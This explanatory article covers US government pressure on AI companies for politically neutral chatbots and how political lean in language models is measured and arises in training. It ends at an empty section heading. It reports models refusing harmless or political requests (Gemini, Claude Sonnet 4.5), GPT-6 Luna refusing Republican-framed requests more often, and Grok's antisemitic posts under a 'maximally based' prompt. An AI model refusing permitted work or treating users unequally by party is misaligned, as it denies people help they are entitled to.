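# Government Demands for Political Neutrality in Language Models

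## What does it mean for a government to demand a politically neutral model?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. Their answers to political questions sometimes favour one side. Since 2025 the US government has pressed the companies behind these models to prevent that, mainly through Executive Order 14319, which limits the models that federal agencies may buy. President Donald Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan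 tool, and its developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

A developer cannot meet a demand for political neutrality just by leaving something out, because a language model has no pre-political state to go back to. By the time it can answer a question about gun control, many people have already influenced the answer, most of them unintentionally.

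### How a model comes to answer a political question

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what text comes next in a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. Given the words "Gun control is", it learns which continuations are common and which are rare in different contexts. The likely next words on a hunting forum differ from those in a public-health journal. The writing is already full of opinions, so nobody needs to add any at this stage. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, predicted in The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report, that this would make the order "extremely difficult" for companies to comply with.

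A model fresh from pretraining continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the gun-control question, it may produce five more questions or an angry forum post. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have people rate competing answers to the same question, and adjust the model to make the higher-rated kind more likely. People can't rate millions of answers, so companies commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as the raters would. Developers can also use written rules. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a list of character traits in training, and it regularly revises the list and calls it experimental. This process can have a political effect without mentioning politics. If raters slightly prefer one way of talking about policing or abortion across thousands of ratings, the model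 shifts towards it.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user types anything. Fortune (2025) described Claude's as "always-on instructions", which include avoiding unsolicited political opinions and using neutral terminology. A company can easily rewrite the system prompt without retraining the model, and a few words can greatly change how the model behaves. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a series of antisemitic tirades. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), xAI blamed outdated code, particularly instructions that told Grok to be "maximally based" (slang for holding strong opinions even if they are troubling) and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct".

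Finally, the wording of the user's own message affects the answer. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a small change to the prompt moves many models to a more neutral stance, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The output is also partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

All these stages appear in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance on the order, which lists what agencies may ask a seller about. The list covers pretraining and post-training, system prompts, and filters that block some outputs. It also covers changes by resellers, because the firm that sells a chatbot to an agency is often not the firm that trained the model, and may have added its own system prompt or filter.

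### One question, several kinds of answer

Suppose a user types: "Should the United States ban assault weapons?" (The answers that follow are made up for illustration.)

A one-sided answer might support a ban on semi-automatic rifles because killers used them in several of America's deadliest mass shootings, and a ban would make such attacks harder to carry out. An equally one-sided answer might oppose a ban because rifles of every kind account for a small share of American gun murders, and a ban would fall mostly on owners who have done nothing wrong. The factual claims about shootings and murders are both true. The answers are biased because of which claim the model picks and what it leaves out, so a model could do well on "truth-seeking" and still fail "ideological neutrality".

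A two-sided answer would give both arguments, add that Congress banned many such weapons from 1994 to 2004 and that researchers still disagree about the effect, and leave the choice to the user. Even this answer can slightly favour one side through the order of the arguments or the space each one gets. The question's wording is also slanted, since many gun owners reject the term "assault weapon". In a refusal, the model would say in a sentence or two that it has no political opinions and can't recommend a policy. That favours neither side, but it doesn't help somebody who wanted to understand the dispute.

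Real chatbots do all of these things. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes in 2025. Gemini consistently refused to answer, on the grounds that an AI has no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly picked an answer but always added context about the debate, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often and sometimes described its choice as arbitrary. Most of the others answered after one or two more prompts. Asked to rate each party from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot either gave both a 50 or did not respond. The exception was Arya, from the conservative social media company Gab, which gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70.

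A model's answers vary by chance, so a single answer is weak evidence of political lean. Researchers try to measure lean as a consistent tilt towards one side over many questions on a stated test. A related idea is even-handedness, which means treating matching requests from opposed sides with equal depth, quality and willingness. If one user wants an essay for the ban and another wants an essay against it, an even-handed model writes two one-sided essays of equal quality. This fits OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which says the company aims for ChatGPT to be objective by default, "with the user in control". It also fits the exemption in Trump's order for judgments that the user prompts.

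### Four levers

Governments have several ways to push a company towards neutrality, and they differ a good deal in law and in force.

The mildest form of demand, at least on its face, is a condition of purchase. The government states what it will pay for, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. Executive Order 14319 works this way, and its preamble includes the concession that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models function in the private market. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the Associated Press that the order was "pretty light touch", since in his reading a company may even pursue an ideological agenda if it discloses how it steers the model. Secreto called the order "softer but still coercive". Both may be right, since Chilson was judging the order's text and Secreto was judging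 the financial pressure. How mild the order is in practice depends a lot on whether companies build a separate model for the government. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, thought some might offer "anti-woke" versions to win federal business. If a company instead sells everyone the same model, the government's terms affect everyone who uses it.

A law or regulation applies whether or not the company wants the state's business. China is the standard example. The Star reported that the country's Cyberspace Administration audits models, approves them before release and requires them to filter out banned content, such as material about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. An agency can also try to stretch an existing law, as when the FTC (2026) proposed treating undisclosed ideological distortion of a model's output as possible consumer deception.

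In an investigation, a legislature or agency demands documents and testimony. It doesn't order changes to any model and may end without a finding, but the company has to pay lawyers and hand over internal messages, and it may well decide to make its product less controversial rather than defend it. The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* described subpoenas to Amazon, Google and other companies over their past efforts to "advance equity" in AI.

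Informal threats, or jawboning, leave the least trace. An official with power over a contract or a merger lets a company know, in a phone call or a social media post, that its chatbot is a problem. This doesn't require a formal rule, so the company may have nothing to challenge in court. Such threats are hard to distinguish from ordinary criticism, which officials are free to make. Trump was expressing an opinion when he said in July 2025 that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, but he said it at the signing of an order about who gets federal contracts.

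### What the First Amendment restrains

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids federal, state and local governments from abridging the freedom of speech, but it does not bind private companies. A company may therefore train a chatbot to argue for one party. Gab has done something close to that with its chatbot Arya, which gave conservative responses to almost every question in the Brookings tests. A user who objects to the slant has no First Amendment claim against the company, though the company may well have one against an official who tries to correct the slant.

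Courts are most hostile to government actions that discriminate by viewpoint or compel speech. Viewpoint discrimination favours or burdens speech because of the opinion it expresses, for example by fining chatbots that argue for gun control but not those that argue against it. Compelled speech is speech that the government forces a private speaker to make or carry, such as a rule that every chatbot add the case for gun ownership whenever a user asks about gun deaths. A legal duty of neutrality risks being both, because the company must carry arguments it had left out and an official must decide which omissions breach the duty.

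Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that does either of these things. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive this test. Judges give the government more freedom when it speaks for itself or spends its own money, which helps explain why attaching conditions to government purchases is attractive. All this assumes that a chatbot's answers are somebody's speech, which is debatable.

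### How it became a political fight

American conservatives had long accused social media companies of censoring them, and soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 they made the same complaint about chatbots. In January 2023, researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". Around the same time, a claim spread on Twitter that ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden but not one about Donald Trump. Brookings checked the claim that April and confirmed it.

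Images from Google's Gemini app came to symbolize this complaint. In early February 2024 Google added a feature to the app that generated images of people. Users who asked for pictures of the American Founding Fathers got Black, Asian and Native American men, and others got ethnically diverse Vikings and Nazis. Google switched off images of people within three weeks. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for a football player, for example, would not always produce the same ethnicity, but it had failed to account for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

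Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley didn't accept that this was a mistake. The investor David Sacks, later Trump's top AI adviser, complained that diversity programming had left the AI incapable of giving accurate answers (Fortune, 2025). Another investor, Marc Andreessen, called the result "100% intentional" on a podcast in December 2024. Google agreed that it had deliberately tuned the system for diversity, and denied only that it had wanted the system to depict George Washington as Black. There is no such admission about political answers in text. In July 2025, scholars told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that there was no proof that any major chatbot had been designed to give liberal answers and censor conservative ones.

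The preamble of Executive Order 14319 cites the Gemini pictures, without naming Google, as its first example of what the government should refuse to buy. They fit the order somewhat awkwardly, because it defines a language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", and Vought's guidance extends to image tools only "where practicable". Sacks said he had turned to Christopher Rufo, an activist known for campaigning against diversity programmes, for a definition of "woke". Grok had made antisemitic posts only weeks before the signing, but they had drawn little comment from the right. Within days of those posts, the Defense Department had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI received contracts too.

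### From the order to the purchasing rules

The order of 23 July 2025 gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance. The guidance came three weeks late, on 11 December, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Also in December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which led to the FTC's proposal (Inside Privacy, 2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, issued a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026 and a revised draft on 17 June, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The FTC published its proposal on 1 July and took comments until 31 July. At the end of September the GSA issued its clause for immediate use, with a formal effective date of 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause mostly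 dropped the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The Pentagon, by contrast, sent its buyers template contract language on 20 October for enforcing the Unbiased AI Principles under that name, and reminded them that compliance is mandatory, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

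## Do language models lean politically, and how can anyone tell?

An agency enforcing the Unbiased AI Principles needs a way to measure political lean, and so does a company trying to show that it complies. Researchers have given models political quizzes, compared their answers with opinion polls, asked ordinary people to rate the answers, sent matching requests from opposing political sides, and graded replies to open questions. Most of the tests that can detect a direction put most leading models to the left of the American centre. Their estimates of the distance vary widely, partly because the tests measure different things and partly because small choices in the set-up can move a result by tens of percentage points.

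### Questionnaires

The oldest method is to give the model a quiz written for people. The Political Compass, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, such as that it's foolish to be proud of one's country of birth because nobody chooses it. The answers determine a position on an economic axis and a social one. The Munich and Hamburg researchers who called ChatGPT left-libertarian in January 2023 used this method with 630 statements from the Political Compass and two European voting-advice sites. The method takes little work, and anyone can repeat it.

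Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), the standard criticism of these tests, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that most earlier studies had forced the model to choose, for example by telling it that it must pick one of the options. Models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced, and different answers again when they could reply freely. The answers also changed with the method of forcing and with small rewordings of the statements. A quiz score may therefore reflect the tester's wording as much as the model.

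Some later researchers kept the questionnaire and improved the scoring. A simple count treats all left-wing answers alike, although agreeing that the rich should pay slightly more tax shows much less than agreeing that the state should own the banks. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, dealt with this by using item response theory, a method that examiners use to allow for hard and easy questions. In a common version, the chance of a left-wing answer is

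P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's lean, b is how far left a respondent must be to have an even chance of giving that answer, and a is how sharply the question separates respondents on either side of that point. A model that agrees only with mild left-wing statements is therefore scored as mildly left, however many of them the quiz contains.

Other researchers objected to the categories. Testers often have a model play a character or sort it into preset ideological types. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) warned in *Beyond Partisan Leaning* that this may create artificial effects and miss how the model behaves in general use. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that a single left-right axis isn't enough to describe a model's politics. In their audit, closed models scored much higher on cultural progressivism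 than models whose developers publish the weights.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) uses role-play instead of a quiz. In one of its 20 scenarios, the model's city becomes a "sanctuary city" and a friend says they must protect their neighbours. Over four stages, the model describes its reaction, weighs conflicting loyalties, names what it won't give up as a deadline approaches, and says what it sacrificed. Three other models rate how strongly each reply shows ten values, half of them liberal and half conservative. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

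Grok's average hides how much its scores varied between scenarios, which was almost four times as much as those of OpenAI's model. A score near the middle can come from consistent moderation or from strong positions that cancel out. The role-play also partly repeats the earlier problem of pushing the model to commit itself, because it sets a deadline. Commitment to a position averaged 4.5 out of 5 in the scenarios, compared with 3.1 when the researchers asked a plain political question.

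The judges may also place replies too far left. Khetan and Khetan gave them three replies written as a check, and they scored the left-wing one at 50, the right-wing one at −62 and the balanced one at 15.5. If 15.5 is the scale's true neutral point, the seven models lean left by roughly 9 to 23 points, not 25 to 39, and Grok leans clearly right. Sakhawat and colleagues saw a similar error when models classified news articles, often labelling neutral ones left-leaning. The same problem could affect every test below in which one model grades another.

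### Opinion polls

A political quiz has no natural zero point, but the public's answers can serve as one. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues took about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and calculated the probability that a model gave each answer. They then measured how far those probabilities were from the distribution of answers among Americans as a whole and in 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and the public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

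It isn't obvious, though, that a chatbot's answers should match a poll. Suppose 60% of people support the death penalty. A model that argued for it six times in ten and against it four times in ten would match the public perfectly, but every user would get a one-sided answer. If the model always set out both arguments instead, its answers wouldn't match any poll.

Whether an answer looks slanted can also depend on whether it is compared with polls or with the parties' positions. When the Washington Post tested chatbots in June 2026, the models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. OpenAI's model also backed higher taxes on the wealthy and electing the president by popular vote. Most Americans have usually supported both in polls. All three answers lean left relative to the two parties, but only the one on the death penalty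 goes against majority opinion.

### Ratings by users of both parties

In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked members of the public to judge the political slant of language models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed people the answers in pairs without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 ratings. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that users saw nearly every model's answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning.

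The most persuasive part of this result is that Democrats also saw a slant. If only Republicans had seen one, their suspicion of technology companies could easily explain it. But the study measures perception, and readers can mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one. The researchers thought this was unlikely to explain their results, because the questions were mostly about trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle. They still cautioned that officials and companies should use perceived slant as only one of several measures.

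The ratings also depend on the models' instructions. When models had a simple instruction to be neutral, users saw less of a left-wing slant, and Republicans in particular noticed the difference. A rating therefore applies to a model together with its system prompt.

### Paired prompts

Even-handedness needs a different test because it concerns how well a model serves people on both sides, not the model's own views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair covers one topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Some requests ask for persuasive essays or funny stories, and others ask about evidence or the model's opinion. A grader checks whether both replies are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would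 earn a low score.

Anthropic's test for even-handedness scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic considered the top four about level. It also measured how often replies acknowledged the other side's view. Opus 4.1 did so most often, at 46%. Llama 4's rate was 31%, slightly below Sonnet 4.5's 35%, so a model can mention counterarguments about as often as a more even-handed one and still treat the two sides unequally.

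Anthropic was grading its own products, and the grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the test. To check the grading, the company had GPT-5 grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The grading was therefore consistent, but two models with similar training could make the same mistake. They also had different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes GPT-5 passing some pairs in which one reply only said that the issue was complex, without doing what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs as failures, and the difference affected Llama 4's score most.

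The comparison between companies is also uneven because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, so GPT-5 might have scored above 89% with ChatGPT's system prompt.

More fundamentally, the score doesn't show which side a model favours. Llama 4's 66% means only that it often treated the two sides differently. A model with a high score can still lean, since it could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax but favour the tax whenever a user asks an open question about inequality. And where the evidence favours one side, an honest pair of replies will be unequal, which the grader may count as bias.

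Anthropic has since reported higher scores, again on its own test. In April, its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gave 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

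In October, Anthropic reported 99% for its three 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that score. It ran 36 pairs of its own with graders from outside Anthropic, and they passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as low as 82%. It also ran one pair repeatedly, a request for an email to a neighbour, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version seven times in ten and the Democratic version once in ten. A model can do well on average and still treat the parties very differently on a few requests, which a 99% score on a fixed set of pairs is unlikely to reveal.

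### Graded answers to open questions

OpenAI tested whether a model's answers change with the political slant of the question. It wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, from different political angles. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. A charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and its conservative counterpart includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". A fair model should give much the same facts and coverage in response to every version.

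A grader checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without good reason. It combines them into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI said its GPT-5 models had cut bias by about 30%. The models showed little or no bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

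OpenAI was also grading its own models, and GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the test relies on OpenAI's own definitions and mainly on US English. The scale is also hard to interpret, since even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions in full, but OpenAI's post contains only a simplified outline of the instructions.

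OpenAI also applied the grader to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. This is less impressive than it sounds because most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many do. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of those in the US touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's traffic is similar, OpenAI's figure would mean bias in fewer than one in 500 political responses. That is still low, but the 5.75% includes people following the news and navigating government services, where a model has few chances to take sides.

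Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations in that sample, though that share may understate their importance. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations touched on politics on Election Day in November 2026, and that people were much more likely to want help deciding about judicial races and ballot measures than about prominent contests. Voters know least about judicial races and ballot measures, and tests built around national controversies barely cover them.

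### The Washington Post test, step by step

In the best-known recent test, Washington Post reporter Kevin Schaul put 30 questions from the Westwood study to the models behind six chatbots. He labelled each answer by whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. Schaul reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the left-only figures for the other models: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers.

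OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that most people don't use its products this way. The objection has some merit, because Schaul had given every model a system prompt with a 30-word limit. Schaul also required ninth-grade language, banned the first person, and told the models not to mention their instructions or "give the essay a title".

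A blogger then repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing these conditions step by step. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
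| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Dropping the word limit gave a better picture of what ordinary users see, because a model answering a question about healthcare in 30 words often has room for only one argument. But the limit doesn't explain everything. Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words on 28 of the 30 questions, so the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 under identical conditions was a real difference between the models. The Post's test is better evidence for that ranking than for the claim that ChatGPT users get one-sided answers four times in five.

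The rest of the system prompt also skewed the results, although none of it mentions politics. Deleting it nearly halved GPT-5.5's left-only share. The blogger tested the sentences separately and suspected the one about the title, because the word "essay" may encourage a model to argue a case, but the differences were within the margin of error. Schaul took the prompt from Westwood and his colleagues, who had used it with a longer word limit, so the same instructions may also have made the answers their 10,007 raters judged more one-sided than usual.

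Unlike the earlier steps, the last one changed what was being measured. The blogger kept only topics on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed, for example, the question of whether the US should use its military to conquer territory for resources, on which the Post counted support as the right-leaning answer. Most Republicans don't hold that view, so it seems unfair to call a model left-wing for rejecting it. But the result covers only live disputes between the parties, while the Post's figure covered all 30 questions. Anyone who thinks a neutral model should also make the case for unpopular positions would reject the change.

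This step accounted for much of the remaining change. The percentages are based on 150 answers per model before the cut (30 questions, asked five times each) and 95 after it. Of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers, 36 were to questions the blogger dropped, as were all 14 of Claude's.

The lean remained despite this. Counting arguments is a crude measure, since a model that set out both sides and then always recommended the left-wing policy would look balanced. The blogger therefore had the remaining answers scored again for preference. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of them, and in 21.1% it gave right-leaning arguments no substantial treatment. Overall, 67.4% of its answers were left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly so. Claude Opus 4.8 showed some preference for the left in 29.5%, but always gave right-leaning views serious consideration. The scoring rated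 81.1% of its answers as even-handed and 15.8% as centre-left.

The graders here were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, newer models from the same two companies. The blogger had them check each other and reviewed a sample by hand. But the judges in PoliticsBench rated a balanced reply as left of centre, and if these newer models do the same, the measured lean is too large. Some questions were also loaded. One offered a choice between government control of college classes and "academic freedom", and few conservatives would agree that they oppose academic freedom.

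### What the tests agree about

The best-supported finding is the direction of the lean. Quizzes, role-play, ratings by members of both parties, and counts of arguments all place most leading models left of the American centre. The replication meant to correct the Post's exaggeration also found a left tilt, though a milder one. The paired prompts can't confirm or contradict this because their scores don't show which way a model leans.

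The tests also produce somewhat similar rankings of which models are more balanced. Users rated Gemini the most neutral and OpenAI's models the most slanted. In Anthropic's paired prompts, Gemini came first and GPT-5 second to last. A year after the user ratings, the Post found the same contrast in newer models. The exception is PoliticsBench, where Gemini and OpenAI's model scored almost the same, at 28 and 29. That may be because role-play pushed both models to take a position, which Gemini usually avoids when a user asks a question directly.

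Models with a conservative reputation are harder to classify. Gab says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", but half of Arya's answers in the Post's test contained only left-leaning arguments. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in that test, but it still gave left-leaning ones more often. Its right-leaning answer on transgender rights matched Musk's public position, which The Decoder took as a sign that somebody had deliberately steered the model on at least some topics.

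The size of the lean remains unsettled. GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers ranged from 16% to 80%, depending on which questions were counted and on instructions that no user would normally give. The lower figures are closer to what people see in ordinary use, where answers are longer and usually mention both sides. There, the lean shows mainly in which side the answer ultimately favors.

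## Where does the lean come from, and how does training change it?

Most of the leading models lean the same way, even though rival companies built them. The lean may come from the text they are all trained on, from the people and rules that shape their answers in post-training, or from the attempt to make them honest and harmless. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one stage of training and keep the rest the same. Outsiders can't do that with ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the training data or partly trained versions of the models. Most of the experiments therefore use small, old or openly published models. These experiments provide good evidence of what can cause a lean, but weaker evidence of what caused it in any particular product.

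### Partisan text in pretraining

The clearest experiment on pretraining data is now dated. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size, which covered left-wing, right-wing and neutral material from news sites and Reddit. They first removed hateful posts so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing. After training, they placed each model on the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to 10. RoBERTa can only fill in missing words, so they followed each statement with "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose" in the gap.

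Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. Training on left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, and training on more text for longer didn't push the models to the extremes. Since only the added text differed between versions, this is good evidence that pretraining text can cause a lean, at least in models of that size and age.

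The lean also affected tasks other than giving opinions. When Feng and colleagues trained the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, the left-wing versions were better at spotting hatred of Black and LGBTQ people, and the right-wing versions were better at spotting hatred of men and white people. Both groups were stricter about falsehoods from the other side's media. For the version trained on right-wing Reddit, overall accuracy at detecting misinformation fell from 88.8% to 86.0%.

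Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used two other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The table shows the results for OLMo 3, the only model for which they also had post-training data.

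| Stage of OLMo 3's training | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Later pretraining on more selective text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Post-training on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Post-training on ranked pairs of answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The true imbalance may be even larger, because on news articles that people had already labelled, the classifiers found only 59% of the left-leaning ones but 75% of the right-leaning ones. A cruder count, based on the reputations of the news outlets in the pretraining data, pointed in the same direction.

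Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice sites, and found an average correlation of 0.88. The documents were least one-sided on law and order, and the models' stances were also weakest on that issue. But eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that different data would have produced a different model. The evidence for that comes from Feng's experiment, which used much older models.

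A model may also look left-wing in the US because it is moderate by world standards. Conservatives in many rich countries, for example, accept public healthcare of a kind that Republicans oppose. This probably explains some of the lean, but it can't explain all of it, because OLMo 3 also took mostly left-wing positions on the European statements.

### What post-training adds

Two older studies compared models before and after post-training. In one, a 2023 comparison with opinion polls, Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's base model davinci matched conservatives and liberals about equally well, at 0.773 and 0.774 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A later OpenAI model with post-training, text-davinci-003, matched both groups less well, and the drop was larger for conservatives (0.683) than for liberals (0.721). One reason is that it usually put nearly all its probability on a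 single answer. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%, higher than his rating among Democrats.

The tuned models' answers were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans. The raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model were a similar group, mostly young people with degrees and almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warned against concluding that the raters' opinions had shaped the model, because OpenAI hadn't published who rated its commercial products. They also tested a tuned model from AI21 Labs, which behaved much like the untuned ones, so post-training doesn't have to produce this shift.

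Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political quizzes to 24 chat models, ten times each. Nearly all the quizzes placed them left of centre on average. Five base models scored close to the centre, which suggests that the lean comes from post-training, but their scores were also hard to distinguish from random answers. About 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, and Rozado agreed with the software's scoring of a sample of their replies only 56% of the time. He called the base-model results inconclusive.

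*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) later avoided the problem by asking models for policy recommendations instead of quiz answers. Base models also gave mostly left-leaning recommendations, though the skew was generally milder than in chat models. Similarly, OLMo 3's base model leans the same way as the finished model, but less consistently. Most likely, pretraining sets the direction of the lean, and post-training, whose few political examples are far more one-sided, usually strengthens it.

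Post-training can also suppress partisanship. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model's completions favored whichever side the opening words suggested. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". After post-training, the model responded to both prompts neutrally, describing the healthcare proposal and listing arguments on abortion.

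Tam also measured partisanship in the model's internal activity. She had earlier used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a simple classifier that distinguished the parties based on this activity, which gave her a scale from Democratic to Republican. On the 84 sentences, the base model's scores covered a range of about 1.75, and the finished model's only about 0.4. Because the classifier came from the finished model, the base model's scores may not measure partisanship exactly. The pattern that separates the parties was still present in the finished model, but it no longer had much influence on the text. Tam concluded that post-training had covered up the partisanship without removing it, and that something as simple as a model inferring a user's party could bring it back.

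She also suggested that the left lean in other studies might come from forcing models to choose an answer. That could explain many of the quiz results, but not why readers from both parties saw a slant in answers that models had written freely.

### Small datasets with wide effects

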